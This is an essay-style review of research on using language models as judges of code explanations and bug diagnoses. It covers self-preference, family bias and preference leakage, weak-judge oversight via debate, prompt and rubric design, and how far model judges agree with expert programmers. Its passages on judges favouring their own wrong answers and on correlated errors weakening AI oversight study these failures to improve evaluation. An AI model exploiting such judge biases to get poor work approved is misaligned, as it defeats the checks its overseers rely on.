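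Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy would predict. Model judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The overlap also grew as models became more capable, so a stronger model may not be a more independent judge.

#### Self-preference, deserved and undeserved

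The extreme case is a judge that grades its own text. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) studied this using summaries of news articles. The better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more strongly it favoured them. But a summary has no single right answer, so it was hard to tell how much of this preference was undeserved.

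Chen and colleagues used tasks with checkable answers to test whether models were right to prefer their own answers. Strong models mostly were. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer in mathematics, that answer was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on factual questions. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but when they were wrong, they tended to choose their own answer more often than weaker models did.

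A judge may also prefer its own wrong answer without favoring itself, because a model that got a question wrong may find the wrong answer convincing whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and counted as self-preference only the extra votes that the judge gave to its own. On short Python programs, for example, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong program a 38.7% probability of being the better one, only 9.0 percentage points more than it gave another model's wrong program.

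With this control, only 10.4% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported remained across 37,448 comparisons. On news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo favoured other models' inferior summaries more than their own. But across the eleven judges tested on Python programs, the remaining self-preference ranged from about zero to 10 points, and it reached 23 points for one judge on factual questions. Chen and colleagues had found that reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference, but with this control the benefit was inconsistent, and Qwen models became more biased.

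If a judge approves wrong answers because it doesn't know better, hiding the author's identity or paraphrasing the text will do little to fix the problem. A good reference answer will help much more. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges wrongly approved their own responses more often than other models' responses, and that an expert reference reduced both the errors and the gap between them.

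#### Families and teachers

Family preference is the same tendency applied to models related to the judge, such as an older model from the same company. There is less evidence on it, and Chen and colleagues leave it to future work. One indirect check comes from the security study, in which Li and colleagues trained a Qwen model using GPT-OSS-120B's verdicts as the reward, then had a larger Qwen model grade it as well. The two judges put its first-attempt success at 21.1% and 20.9%, so the Qwen judge did not obviously favour the related model. But training might also have taught the model to write answers that GPT-OSS-120B overrates, and if the Qwen judge overrated them by a similar amount, the scores would still nearly match. Both judges also had the true description of each flaw, which left less room for preference to affect their verdicts.

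Preference leakage arises when the generator was trained on text written by the judge or a related model. The generator picks up that model's habits of phrasing and reasoning, and the judge then favours them. *Preference Leakage* (2025), which introduced the term, covers cases where the judge and the model that wrote the training text are the same, where one is derived from the other, and where both belong to one family. Judges favoured the related generators in all three cases. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) lists leakage among the factors that researchers have linked to self-preference, and examines ways to reduce the bias through response style and training data.

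Leakage is easy to overlook because the generator and the judge may come from different companies. For example, a Mistral model trained on GPT-3.5-Turbo's repairs counts as partly an OpenAI model when checking for leakage.

### GPT-4 as a judge of GPT-3.5-Turbo's students

GPT-4 wrote none of the rationales in the repair study, so there was no self-preference in the strict sense. There might have been family preference in the rationale-only arm, where GPT-4 graded rationales from an older model in the same family. There might also have been preference leakage in the other arm, where the student models had trained on that older model's repairs.

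If GPT-4 favoured its family's style, it would probably have favoured the original over the students' imitation. Its approval rate was higher in the rationale-only arm, by 4.5 points for Perl, Go and Swift and by 12 points for the common languages, and some of those gaps could be bias. Such bias threatens Wong and colleagues' main claim less, because good rationales far outnumbered successful repairs. Even if a fifth of GPT-4's approvals in that arm were undeserved, about 73% of the low-resource rationales would still be good, while only 10% of the repairs passed.

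The larger worry is that GPT-4 may not have known what was wrong with the programs. If it could not have fixed a Swift program itself, the results of Krumdick and colleagues suggest that its verdict on someone else's diagnosis might be little better than chance, and most of its mistakes could well be approvals. Wong and colleagues already had the failed programs and the tests, so they could have checked this with little extra work. They could have asked GPT-4 to repair the same programs, run the tests on its repairs, and compared its verdicts on the programs it could fix with its verdicts on those it couldn't. A similar approval rate in both groups would prove little, but the verdicts on the programs it couldn't fix would be the ones to send to an expert.

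### When no model is stronger than the generator

When the generator is the best model available, there is no stronger judge. A researcher studying its explanations can have it grade itself or use a judge that is weaker overall. Self-grading is the riskier choice if the verdicts are also used for training. Zhou (2026) argues in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that such training wrongly assumes that a model's verdict on an answer tracks whether the answer is correct.

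Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) studied the weaker judge in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. They compared three arrangements:

- The judge answers the question by itself.
- In "consultancy", one stronger model argues for an answer, which may be right or wrong, and the judge can ask it questions.
- In "debate", two stronger models argue for opposing answers.

Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every kind of task, including coding, when the consultant argued for a randomly assigned side. Judges also did better with debate than without help on reading questions where only the debaters could see the passage. When the judge had the same information as the debaters but reasoned less well, the results of comparing debate with no help were mixed.

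A judge that reads a single rationale is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy, who gets one confident argument and no opposing one. A researcher could have a second strong model, preferably from another family, argue that the explanation is wrong. The mixed results suggest that this will help most when the critic can supply something the judge lacks, such as a passage from the language's documentation or an input on which the program fails.

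Giving the judge expert reference answers is the better-supported remedy. In the finance study, Qwen 2.5 7B was a weak judge of strong models without these answers and a usable one with them. A weaker judge will still need a fair number of expert labels, because no statistical correction can cut the number needed by more than half when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates.

### A selection procedure

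1. **Trace the generator's relatives.** Find out which company made it and which models' outputs it was trained on. Prefer judges from outside those families, but don't reject a much better judge on family grounds alone.
2. **Make the candidates do the task.** Draw about 50 problems from the study for each language and have every candidate do what the explanations are about, such as repairing the failed program. Run the tests. A candidate that solves 40 of 50 probably has a true rate between 67% and 89%.
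3. **Give the generator the same problems.** Count only those that one model solved and the other didn't. If the judge wins 12 of these and the generator wins three, a split that uneven would occur by chance only about 4% of the time between equal models. That is reasonable evidence that the judge is stronger on this task, whatever the general rankings suggest.
4. **Read the shared failures.** Where both models failed, see whether they failed in the same way. If both try to declare a Swift parameter with `var`, the judge will probably approve that advice.
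5. **Keep the solutions that pass** and give them to the judge as references. Problems that no candidate could solve should go to an expert, or at least be reported separately.
6. **Compare the remaining candidates as graders** on a small batch of explanations with expert labels, including plenty of bad ones. Choose on this result, even if the winner was not the best solver.
7. **Regrade a sample with a judge from another family**, or with a panel drawn from several. If the comparison between generators changes, do not rely on either judge for that comparison until an expert has looked at the disagreements.

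## Writing the criteria and the prompt

A judge that knows the language still needs to know what counts as a good explanation, and "good" can mean several things:

- true, if every claim about the program and the language is correct
- sufficient, if a reader who acts on it ends up with a working program
- complete, if it covers every fault and not only the first
- concise, if it leaves out what the reader doesn't need
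- clear, if its intended reader can follow it
- faithful, if it describes how the model really reached its answer

An explanation can easily have one of these qualities and lack another. The Python function below should multiply the odd digits of a number, or return 0 if there are none. It is adapted from a problem in the repair study by Wong and colleagues.

```python
def digits(n):
    product = 1
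    for digit in str(n):
        if int(digit) % 2 == 1:
            product *= int(digit)
    return product
```

For 2468 it returns 1, because `product` starts at 1 and no digit changes it.

| Explanation | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| "The result is wrong when every digit is even." | True, concise | Sufficient: it gives no cause and no remedy |
| "The loop skips the last digit. Count the odd digits and return 0 if there are none." | Sufficient: the advice works | True: the loop reads every digit |
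| "`product` stays at 1 when every digit is even. Start it at 0 instead." | True about the cause | Sufficient: every result would now be 0 |
| "An empty product yields the multiplicative identity; special-case it to 0." | True, concise, sufficient for an expert | Clear: a beginner would be lost |

Completeness matters when a program has more than one fault. If this function also had to accept negative numbers, it would crash on the minus sign. An explanation that covered only even digits would then be true but incomplete.

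Nobody can judge from the text alone whether a rationale is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model arrived at its code. The model might remember the solution from its training data and then write a plausible diagnosis to go with it. Detecting this requires an experiment on the model, such as altering its rationale to see whether its code changes too. Faithfulness therefore shouldn't be one of the criteria for a judge that sees only the rationale.

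Whether a rationale is sufficient depends on who reads it. In a Perl example from the repair study, a function removes lowercase vowels but leaves the capitals. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rationale recommends adding the `i` flag "at the end of the pattern". A Perl programmer would know to put the flag after the final slash, but the student model put it straight after the pattern and produced invalid code. Wong and colleagues reasonably blame the student's lack of Perl knowledge. But the judge has to decide whether the rationale gives enough detail to fix the code, and the prompt doesn't specify who will fix it. The same detail could be enough for a programmer but not for the student.

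### Three published schemes

Ni, Allamanis and colleagues (2024), in *NExT*, trained a model to explain and repair Python bugs using execution traces, which record the values of variables as a program runs. They had people rate rationales from three models on 104 repair tasks. The raters answered two questions about each rationale, whether it explained the bug and whether it suggested a fix, and chose from three grades:

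- completely correct and very helpful (1 point)
- partly correct, with minor errors, but still helpful (half a point)
- incorrect and not helpful (no points)

GPT-3.5's rationales got 43, 26 and 35 of these grades for explaining the bug, and 44, 16 and 44 for suggesting a fix, for an average score of 51.9%. Asking two questions is an advantage because it separates a correct diagnosis from wrong advice, such as the suggestion to start `product` at 0. The grades are less well designed because each one combines correctness with helpfulness, so a rater has no suitable grade for a statement that is true but of little use.

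Ni and colleagues also tested sufficiency without a judge, by giving each rationale to smaller models and counting how many of their repairs passed. The smaller models succeeded 28.8% of the time with the trained model's rationales, 26.6% with GPT-3.5's and 22.5% with those of the original, untrained model. Human raters also scored the first two similarly and the untrained model much lower.

This is nearly the same experiment as the rationale-only arm of the repair study, but Ni and colleagues treat a low pass rate as a sign of poor rationales, while Wong and colleagues treat it as a sign that the student doesn't know the language.

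In *Towards Explainable Vulnerability Detection with Large Language Models*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2024) graded explanations of security flaws in C and C++ on three criteria, each scored 0 or 1. Accuracy means the explanation identifies the flaw correctly and gets the details right. Clarity means a developer can easily follow it, and actionability means it gives practical advice on fixing the flaw. Two of the researchers graded a sample, and so did GPT-3.5. The table gives the percentages that passed among 224 explanations of flaws from real projects.

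| Criterion | Human reviewers | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73.3 | 96.4 |
| Clarity | 94.1 | 95.0 |
| Actionability | 80.5 | 67.9 |
| All three | 59.7 | 67.9 |

The two sets of grades look fairly close on the bottom row only because GPT-3.5 passed far too many explanations on accuracy and too few on actionability. A single overall grade would have hidden these errors. GPT-3.5 also passed exactly the same share of explanations on all three criteria together as on actionability alone, so every explanation it graded as actionable must also have passed on accuracy and clarity. All three grades may reflect one general impression of each explanation.

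Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrik's Cube*, wrote a general rubric for explanations of any kind. An evaluator first checks that the required parts are there. The simplest type of explanation needs an action and a reason, a justification also needs evidence, and an argument also needs some appeal to the reader. The evaluator then answers up to eight yes-or-no questions:

- Six apply to every explanation: grammar, word choice, cohesion, conciseness, appropriateness and coherence.
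- Plausibility applies once there is evidence.
- Clarity of stance applies to arguments.

Galvan-Sosa and colleagues left out fidelity as too specific to AI systems, and general clarity as too vague.

This rubric suits essays better than bug reports because evaluators judge whether the evidence is plausible, not whether it is true. The models in the study graded learners' essays correctly only 47.6% of the time, yet the evaluators rated few explanations as bad on any task, and their main complaint was wordiness. Under this rubric, a concise but false diagnosis of a Swift error could pass, while a correct but repetitive one could fail.

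The two questions from NExT are the best starting point for grading bug diagnoses, with truth graded separately from usefulness. Conciseness and clarity are worth grading only if the researchers will draw a conclusion about them.

### The form of the verdict

A judge can grade explanations one at a time or compare them in pairs. A comparison can show which explanation is better, but both may be wrong. Wong and colleagues wanted to know what share of rationales were good, so they had to grade each one alone. Pairs make more sense for choosing between two generators, but the order of the explanations can affect the result. GPT-4 sometimes changed its verdict when the order was swapped in the original study by Zheng and colleagues, so the judge should see each pair in both orders.

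**Two grades or a scale.** *RECITE* (Ro and Abbasi-Asl, 2026) appears to offer strong evidence for a scale. GPT-4o judged whether a model's rewritten entry rules for a clinical trial matched the real revision, and ten experts supplied 200 ratings for comparison. Agreement (kappa) between GPT-4o and the experts was 0.29 when the verdict was either acceptable or not, and 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 4.

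However, the second figure is a quadratic-weighted kappa, which gives little weight to near misses. On a five-point scale, a disagreement of d points counts as d²/16 of a complete disagreement, so a one-point difference counts as only 1/16. Suppose an expert gives each of the five grades to 20 of 100 explanations, and the judge's grade is always one point higher, except when the expert gives a 4, the top grade, and the judge does too. They agree exactly on only 20 explanations. Ordinary kappa is 0, but quadratic-weighted kappa is 0.80.

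The low figure for two grades may also be due to GPT-4o's strict use of "acceptable". When it judged its own rewritten rules, it called only 20% of them acceptable. On the scale, it gave 75% of them at least a 3 ("largely equivalent" to the real revision) and 25% a 4 (fully equivalent), so it seems to have used "acceptable" to mean roughly a 4. An expert who accepted a 3 would have disagreed with it on about half the items, even if both identified the same strengths and weaknesses in every one.

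The better lesson from RECITE is to describe what earns each grade. Two grades are enough for judging whether a statement is true. A middle grade, if the prompt defines it, helps with diagnoses that name one real cause but miss another. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems of Large Language Models* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) found that some judges invented a middle grade, "somewhat similar", when the prompt allowed only similar or not similar.

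The results from Mao and colleagues support grading each criterion separately rather than giving one overall grade. A short script can then combine the grades by a fixed rule. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues did something similar when they used GPT-4o as an evaluator. They had it answer the questions about parts and qualities but not give a final verdict, hoping to limit its preference for its own text.

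### Reasons, examples and personas

Biskupski and Kleber compared five types of prompt across dozens of models acting as judges. The models graded 534 items, such as chatbot replies that might be harmful and answers that might be false. Biskupski and Kleber measured performance with F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of flagged items that deserved a flag with the share of items deserving a flag that received one.

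- A basic prompt that put the verdict before the explanation did slightly worse than one that put it after, especially with smaller models.
- A prompt that led the judge through its reasoning worked best for most larger models. GPT-4o reached its highest score, 0.96, this way. Most smaller models did better with a basic prompt or a plain list of detailed criteria.
- A prompt that had the judge reassess its own reasoning was longer and gave less consistent results.
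- A second call, in which the same model reviewed its first verdict, made nearly every combination worse, though GPT-4o lost only 0.01.

These differences are mostly small, one person supplied all the correct labels, and none of the tasks involved explaining code. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* compared four prompts on software tasks. Still, putting reasons first takes little effort and makes sense, because a reason that comes after the verdict can't change it. The order matters less with models that reason before they reply.

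The effect of worked examples is harder to assess. Biskupski and Kleber attribute part of the improvement in larger models to examples of the judging process, but their prompts also differed in other ways. A researcher who includes examples should choose ones where the quality of the writing doesn't match the accuracy of the content, such as a fluent diagnosis that is false and a clumsy one that is correct. The examples should come from problems outside the study.

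Many prompts open with a persona, such as "You are a senior Swift engineer". Biskupski and Kleber didn't test one, and the direct tests of personas come from dietetics and mental health. A persona gives the judge no new facts about Swift, so it is a poor substitute for a compiler message.

### What to give the judge

The best evidence on this comes from patches, which are proposed changes to code. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), three human raters at Google each wrote a rubric for five bugs and then judged 52 patches that had passed the failing test. Their agreement was poor, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.31. When one rater judged the same patches again with a colleague's rubric, the two sets of verdicts had a kappa of only 0.35 to 0.49, so much of the disagreement was about what a valid fix had to do. Three new raters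 who shared a carefully written set of rubrics reached 0.66.

Shi and colleagues then had Gemini 2.5 Pro draft a rubric for each of 50 bugs, using the bug report and the correct patch. Each draft followed a template that covered the root cause, the requirements for a valid fix, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable fixes. One engineer corrected each draft and another approved the changes.

They edited 44 of the 50 drafts, mostly by cutting. In 31 drafts they removed needless demands, such as a rule that changes must be minimal. In ten they loosened requirements that only the original patch would have met, and in nine they corrected false statements, including wrong diagnoses of the bug.

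Gemini then judged 115 patches with four kinds of help, and Shi and colleagues compared its verdicts with a consensus of three people. The specificity figures below are calculated from the published results.

| What the judge had | Kappa | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric corrected by engineers | 0.57 | 93% | 69% |
| Uncorrected draft rubric | 0.38 | 66% | 73% |
| Draft rubric without the template | 0.29 | 82% | about 50% |
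| Correct patch, no rubric | 0.39 | 84% | 59% |

The engineers' corrections mainly stopped the judge from rejecting good patches. They did not reduce approvals of bad patches, which rose from 19 to 22. The template seems to have done more to prevent those approvals, since the judge approved about half of the bad patches without it. On the 81 patches where the human raters had agreed from the start, kappa with the corrected rubrics was 0.75.

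The human raters used the corrected rubrics too, so a mistake in a rubric could have led the judge and the raters to the same wrong answer. Shi and colleagues also found five cases in which the judge rejected a patch for a compilation error even though the patch had passed its tests. The prompt should include the test results and tell the judge to treat them as settled.

A rubric of this kind for the `digits` function would be short. The bug occurs because `product` stays at 1 when there are no odd digits. A good explanation must say that the function should return 0 in that case. Counting the odd digits and setting a flag are acceptable fixes, but starting `product` at 0 is not.

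The effort of writing rubrics is harder to justify for explanations than for patches. Shi and colleagues could reuse each rubric for up to 20 patches to the same bug. In the repair study, the rationales concerned hundreds of different failed programs, so a rubric for each program would have applied to only a few rationales. A program that passes the tests takes less work to obtain as a reference, and the candidate judges may already have produced one during selection.

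#### When the judge disagrees with the reference

A reference answer helps only if the judge uses it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the reference answers to factual questions with false ones and had judges grade strictly against them. An answer that matched the false reference therefore counted as correct.

Replacing the reference answer with a randomly chosen one of the same type lowered GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge on science questions from 98.5% to 49.8%. A plausible replacement still lowered it by 22 points. The judges often rejected answers that matched the reference they were given. The effect almost disappeared when the replacement agreed with the judge's own answer.

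Newer models and models that reason first did much better. GPT-5 lost less than three points on every dataset. On the science questions with random replacements, the ordinary version of Qwen-3-30B lost 49.3 points and the reasoning version lost 13.8. Changes to the prompt helped GPT-4o less. A firmer instruction to follow the reference cut its loss from 48.7 points to 34.1, while a request to reason step by step increased it to 66.2. With plausible replacements, step-by-step reasoning reduced the loss slightly, from 22.0 points to 17.8.

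Lee and colleagues studied short factual answers, but the same conflict could easily arise in code. A judge trained partly on old Swift tutorials may still treat `var` parameters in functions as valid, even when the reference solution avoids them. A compiler error rejecting the declaration would address the point directly.

References are sometimes wrong, and Krumdick and colleagues found that false ones badly damaged judges' grading. So it is safer to have the judge follow the reference but report any objection separately, so that a person can look into it.

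### Rewriting the repair study's prompt

The prompt that Wong and colleagues printed tests sufficiency but not truth. The version below is an untested proposal based on the evidence above. Each step gives wording and the reason for it, using Swift as the example.

1. **Name the language and its version.** "This is a Swift 5 program. It fails at least one test." Rules change between versions, and advice that was right for Swift 2 may be wrong now.

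2. **Supply the facts.** The judge gets the problem, the failed program, the error output and a repaired program that passes. "Treat the test results as settled. The repaired program is one correct solution, and others may be just as good." The last sentence guards against the fault that Shi and colleagues found in ten of their draft rubrics, which rejected any fix unlike the original.

3. **Rule out irrelevant qualities.** "Ignore style, length and tone." The study draws no conclusions about them.

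4. **Require a quotation of anything false.** "Copy out, word for word, every false statement about the program, the language or the remedy. After each, give an input, a compiler message or a language rule that proves it false. If there are none, write 'none'." This makes the judge look for errors before it reaches a verdict. A script can confirm that the quoted words really occur in the rationale, and a person can check one disputed sentence instead of the whole text.

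5. **Ask about the cause.** "Does the rationale correctly explain why the program fails? Answer 'correct', 'partly correct', 'wrong' or 'not stated'. 'Partly correct' means that it names a real cause but misses another that also makes a test fail." A rationale can no longer pass on good advice alone.

6. **Ask about the remedy, and name the reader.** "Suppose a competent Swift programmer makes exactly the changes described and no others. Would the program pass the tests? Answer 'yes', 'no' or 'cannot tell'." The words "no others" matter because a competent programmer could fix many of these programs without any rationale. Naming a competent reader also keeps the student model's weak Swift out of the grade, which is what Wong and colleagues needed in order to separate the two obstacles to repair.

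7. **Leave room for an objection.** "If you think the repaired program or a test result is wrong, say so here, but grade as if it were right." The judge then has less reason to override the reference silently.

8. **Let a script give the overall grade.** A rationale is good only if the cause is correct, the remedy works and the judge has quoted nothing false. Any "cannot tell" or objection goes to an expert. The three separate answers stay on file, so a researcher can see later which one lowered a grade.

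A Go example from the repair study shows what the new prompt could catch. The function should return the largest prime factor of a number n, but the failed code checks only a few fixed factors. GPT-3.5-Turbo correctly identifies the fixed factors as a problem in its rationale, then suggests checking every number "starting from 2 up to the square root" of n and keeping the prime factors. Wong and colleagues call this rationale "stellar" and attribute the failure to the student model, which wrote the square root in a form that Go doesn't allow.

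The advice is wrong in any language. The square root of 15 is about 3.9, so the search finds 3 and never reaches 5, which is the right answer. For a prime number such as 7, it finds nothing at all. The original prompt could easily produce "Good" here, since the rationale has plenty of detail. Correct answers to the new prompt would be:

| Part of the verdict | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| False statement | The instruction to stop at the square root |
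| Proof | For 15, it gives 3 instead of 5 |
| Cause | Correct |
| Remedy | No |
| Overall grade, from the script | Bad |

A judge might still miss the error, and a weak one probably would. But if a judge offered 15 as proof, someone who doesn't know Go could check the claim by hand.

The main risk of the new wording is that a judge told to find false statements may report errors that aren't there or count harmless simplifications as false. Researchers should therefore run both prompts on the same expert-labeled explanations and check whether the new prompt rejects more good explanations as well as more bad ones.

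## How far model judges agree with expert programmers

Even with a careful prompt, a judge's grades may not match those of a qualified programmer. Researchers have compared the two on code summaries, bug explanations, student work and code comments, and found anything from close agreement to almost none. GPT-4o alone has produced results near both ends of that range on similar tasks, so agreement depends a good deal on which texts a study includes and which questions the raters answer about them.

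Each comparison between a model judge and experts also needs a figure for how well the experts agreed with one another. If two experts often give different grades, no judge can consistently match both.

### Early results with GPT-4

*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* reports the most detailed of the early comparisons. Nine people graded 1,163 summaries of long Java and Python functions. All nine had a master's degree in computing, and they averaged about six years' experience with Java and seven with Python. Five models wrote most of the summaries, and the functions' developers wrote the rest. Three people graded each summary from 1 to 5 on content adequacy (how much of the information in the code it covers), conciseness, and fluency and understandability.

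On content adequacy, the human graders agreed with each other at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81 for Java and 0.69 for Python, while GPT-4-turbo's alpha with them was 0.58 and 0.63. Its agreement was lower on conciseness (0.40 and 0.36) and on fluency (0.29 and 0.44), where the humans reached between 0.56 and 0.62. The true gap is probably wider, because the researchers compared GPT-4-turbo with the median of three human grades, which is steadier than one person's grade and therefore easier to agree with.

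GPT-4-turbo was better at comparing the sources of the summaries. On content adequacy in Java, it ranked the five models and the human developers in the same order as the human raters did, except that it swapped the bottom two. It also showed no sign of favoring its own summaries.

The other judges agreed much less with the programmers. GPT-3.5-Turbo's alpha on content adequacy was 0.18 for Java and 0.17 for Python. The alphas for three CodeLlama models, with 7 to 34 billion parameters, were mostly near or below zero, and the two smaller models gave almost every summary a 4 for content adequacy. The researchers left out the DeepSeek Coder models because they returned no grade for more than half of the summaries.

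The researchers tried four prompts: a simple one, one with the human raters' scoring guidelines, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one with both additions. GPT-4-turbo's alpha on content adequacy in Java stayed between 0.52 and 0.60, and the researchers conclude that the prompt made little difference overall. That conclusion fits the ranking of the judges better than it fits the results for conciseness, where GPT-4-turbo's alpha in Python ranged from 0.03 to 0.42.

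Adding the guidelines to the simple prompt lowered GPT-4-turbo's agreement on all three criteria in both languages. The guidelines only described what each grade meant, whereas the corrected rubrics that had helped Gemini judge patches at Google contained facts about each bug.

None of the three criteria directly measures whether a summary is true. A second experiment in the same study comes closer by having GPT-4-turbo read a task description and a function, then decide whether the function was correct. The researchers checked its verdicts by running tests on 1,405 Java functions and 1,281 Python functions.

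In Java, GPT-4-turbo approved 72% of the correct functions but also 50% of the wrong ones. In Python, it approved only 46% of the correct functions and 35% of the wrong ones. Cohen's kappa between its verdicts and the test results was 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python. A model that can't reliably judge whether a function works will probably also misjudge explanations of why it fails, although it would have the error message as evidence.

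GPT-4-turbo did much better on bugs that the researchers planted. They took 332 functions that it had correctly approved and used a tool to put one small bug in each. GPT-4-turbo rejected at least 88% of the altered functions. The researchers also rewrote functions it had approved in ways that didn't affect what the code did, and it rejected 21% of these in Java and 36% in Python. Some of its success with the planted bugs may therefore have come from a tendency to reject any altered code.

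#### The same task with a very different result

*Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* tested two large models of the time, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2.5, as judges of 150 summaries of 50 pieces of code. Two people who knew the programming languages gave each summary an overall grade from 1 to 5, and their grades had a rank correlation (Spearman's rho) of 0.74. The correlation with their average grade was only 0.25 for GPT-4o and 0.18 for DeepSeek-V2.5.

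GPT-4o judged some other coding tasks better. On 150 programs translated from one language to another, its agreement with the same two people was 0.71, compared with 0.83 between the two people. On 150 programs written from a description, its agreement with them was 0.55, compared with 0.75 between them.

The researchers blame the length of the summaries. They wanted a short statement of what the code was for, but many of the generators explained the code step by step. One summary of a method that filters the contents of a directory described the method's error logging and debugging output. The human raters gave it an average of 2.75, but GPT-4o gave it 5 and praised it as concise.

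This may also explain much of the difference from the larger study, which scored each quality separately, so a long and thorough summary could get 5 for content adequacy and 2 for conciseness. Here, each rater had to combine such qualities into one grade, and GPT-4o gave brevity less weight than the human raters did. The correlation of 0.25 could understate how well a model would agree with experts on bug diagnoses, where a false statement matters far more than an unnecessary one.

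#### Feedback on students' Dart programs

*Open Source Language Models Can Provide Feedback* (Koutcheme, Hellas and colleagues, 2024) is the closest match to the repair study. Students on an introductory course at Aalto University in Finland had asked for help with Dart programs that failed their tests. GPT-3.5 wrote feedback for 150 of these requests, ten for each of 15 exercises. An experienced programming teacher answered three yes-or-no questions about each piece of feedback: whether it mentioned every real fault, whether it mentioned at least one, and whether it avoided inventing faults.

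GPT-4 answered the same questions with a model solution in its prompt. Its kappa with the teacher was 0.48 on whether the feedback mentioned every fault, 0.22 on whether it mentioned at least one, and 0.40 on whether it invented none. The 0.22 is hard to interpret because 127 of the 150 pieces of feedback met that criterion, leaving only 23 failures to detect.

GPT-4 overrated the feedback. It marked 113 pieces as covering every fault, while the teacher marked 82. The published figures imply that it approved roughly half of the feedback that missed a fault and roughly half of the feedback that reported a nonexistent one. It rarely rejected feedback that the teacher had accepted.

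Koutcheme and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 was less proficient in Dart than in Python. They also say the teacher may sometimes have been wrong, which nobody can check with only one set of labels. They advise against using GPT-4 to approve individual pieces of feedback before students see them, but think it could be useful for comparing models or prompts across many responses.

In the repair study, GPT-4 had no reference solution to compare the rationales with, so there is little reason to expect it caught bad rationales in Perl or Swift more reliably than it caught bad feedback in Dart.

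### High agreement when almost everything is good

Two studies from 2026 report high agreement that comes mostly from having few bad explanations to reject.

Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, studied explanations of why a program fails a test. They translated bugs from open-source Java projects into Python so that models would be less likely to remember the fixes. For the comparison with people, gpt-5-mini wrote 24 explanations, three for each of eight bugs.

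Twelve people rated them, mostly graduate students in computing, many of whom had worked in industry. They saw a short description of each bug's real cause. Each person passed or failed every explanation on four criteria:

- whether it identified the problem
- whether it clearly explained how the fault led to the failure
- whether it gave the developer something concrete to do
- whether it was brief

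Three judges graded the same explanations: gpt-5-mini itself, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok-4.1-fast. On average, they agreed with an individual rater 86% of the time on identifying the problem, 74% on clarity, 88% on giving the reader something to do and 58% on brevity. Porbeck and colleagues conclude that model judges are a reliable substitute for people on all of these criteria except brevity.

The same data support a much weaker conclusion. The raters passed the explanations 91%, 78% and 90% of the time on those three criteria, so a judge that passed every explanation would have agreed with them at least as often as any of the three judges did. Grok-4.1-fast did pass every explanation on the third criterion, which gave it 90% agreement. Cohen's kappa, calculated from the published percentages, is between −0.02 and 0.16 for every judge on every criterion, including brevity.

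These low values don't show whether the judges could recognise a bad explanation, because the set apparently contained none that most raters thought was bad. The published figures imply that at least half of the raters passed each of the 24 explanations on each of the first three criteria.

The researchers also have indirect evidence that the grades carried some information. They varied the debugging information behind each explanation, scored the results, and had the same model repair the bugs with the explanations in its prompt. In the largest batch, DeepSeek-V3.2's repairs passed 89% of the time with the highest-scoring quarter of explanations, 34% with the lowest-scoring quarter, and 50% with no explanation. The 55-point gap between the top and bottom quarters is hard to dismiss, even with only 12 bugs, although part of each score came from automatic checks and some of the gap may exist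 because easy bugs are easier both to explain and to fix.

#### A score of 96% that misses most errors

In *Exploring the Effectiveness of Using LLMs for Automated Assessment of Student Self–Explanations*, Lekshmi-Narayanan, Hassany and Brusilovsky (2026) used GPT-3.5-Turbo to grade students' explanations of individual lines in four programs. They report an accuracy of 96%, compared with 65% for the best method based on similarity to an expert's explanation.

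Human annotators had marked 1,794 of the 1,854 student explanations as correct and 60 as incorrect, so a judge that approved everything would have scored 97%. The researchers tried to balance the set by having another model write 1,794 incorrect explanations. But the counts they published for GPT-3.5-Turbo add up to the original 1,854, while those for the similarity methods add up to the larger, balanced set, so the 96% and the 65% are not comparable.

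They tried three prompts, which differed in how they defined a correct explanation. The published counts, added up, give these totals:

| Definition of "correct" in the prompt | Incorrect explanations caught, out of 60 | Correct explanations rejected, out of 1,794 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 22 |
| Describes what the line does when it runs | 14 | 20 |
| Describes the line's role in solving the problem | 31 | 337 |

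The first two prompts were both 96% accurate, although one caught 14 errors and the other caught only one. Kappa for the second prompt is about 0.28. The third prompt caught the most errors but rejected nearly a fifth of the correct explanations, probably because many students had described what a line did without saying why the program needed it. GPT-3.5-Turbo was old by 2026, and a newer model would very likely do better.

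### Decompiled code

Shang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text Matching*, obtained much better results on decompiled code, which seems harder. Security analysts often have only the compiled version of a program. A decompiler can turn it into something like C code, but without the original comments or meaningful names. Models then help by suggesting a name for each function, summarising what it does, or rewriting the code to make it easier to read.

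Three of the researchers, each with more than three years' experience in this work, graded 411 names, 411 summaries and 411 pieces of rewritten code from 1 to 5. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.80 for names, 0.71 for summaries and 0.66 for rewritten code. Nine models then graded the same 1,233 outputs. The best rank correlation with the experts' final grades was 0.79 for names and 0.77 for summaries, both from Gemini-2.5-Flash, and 0.70 for rewritten code, from DeepSeek-V3.2.

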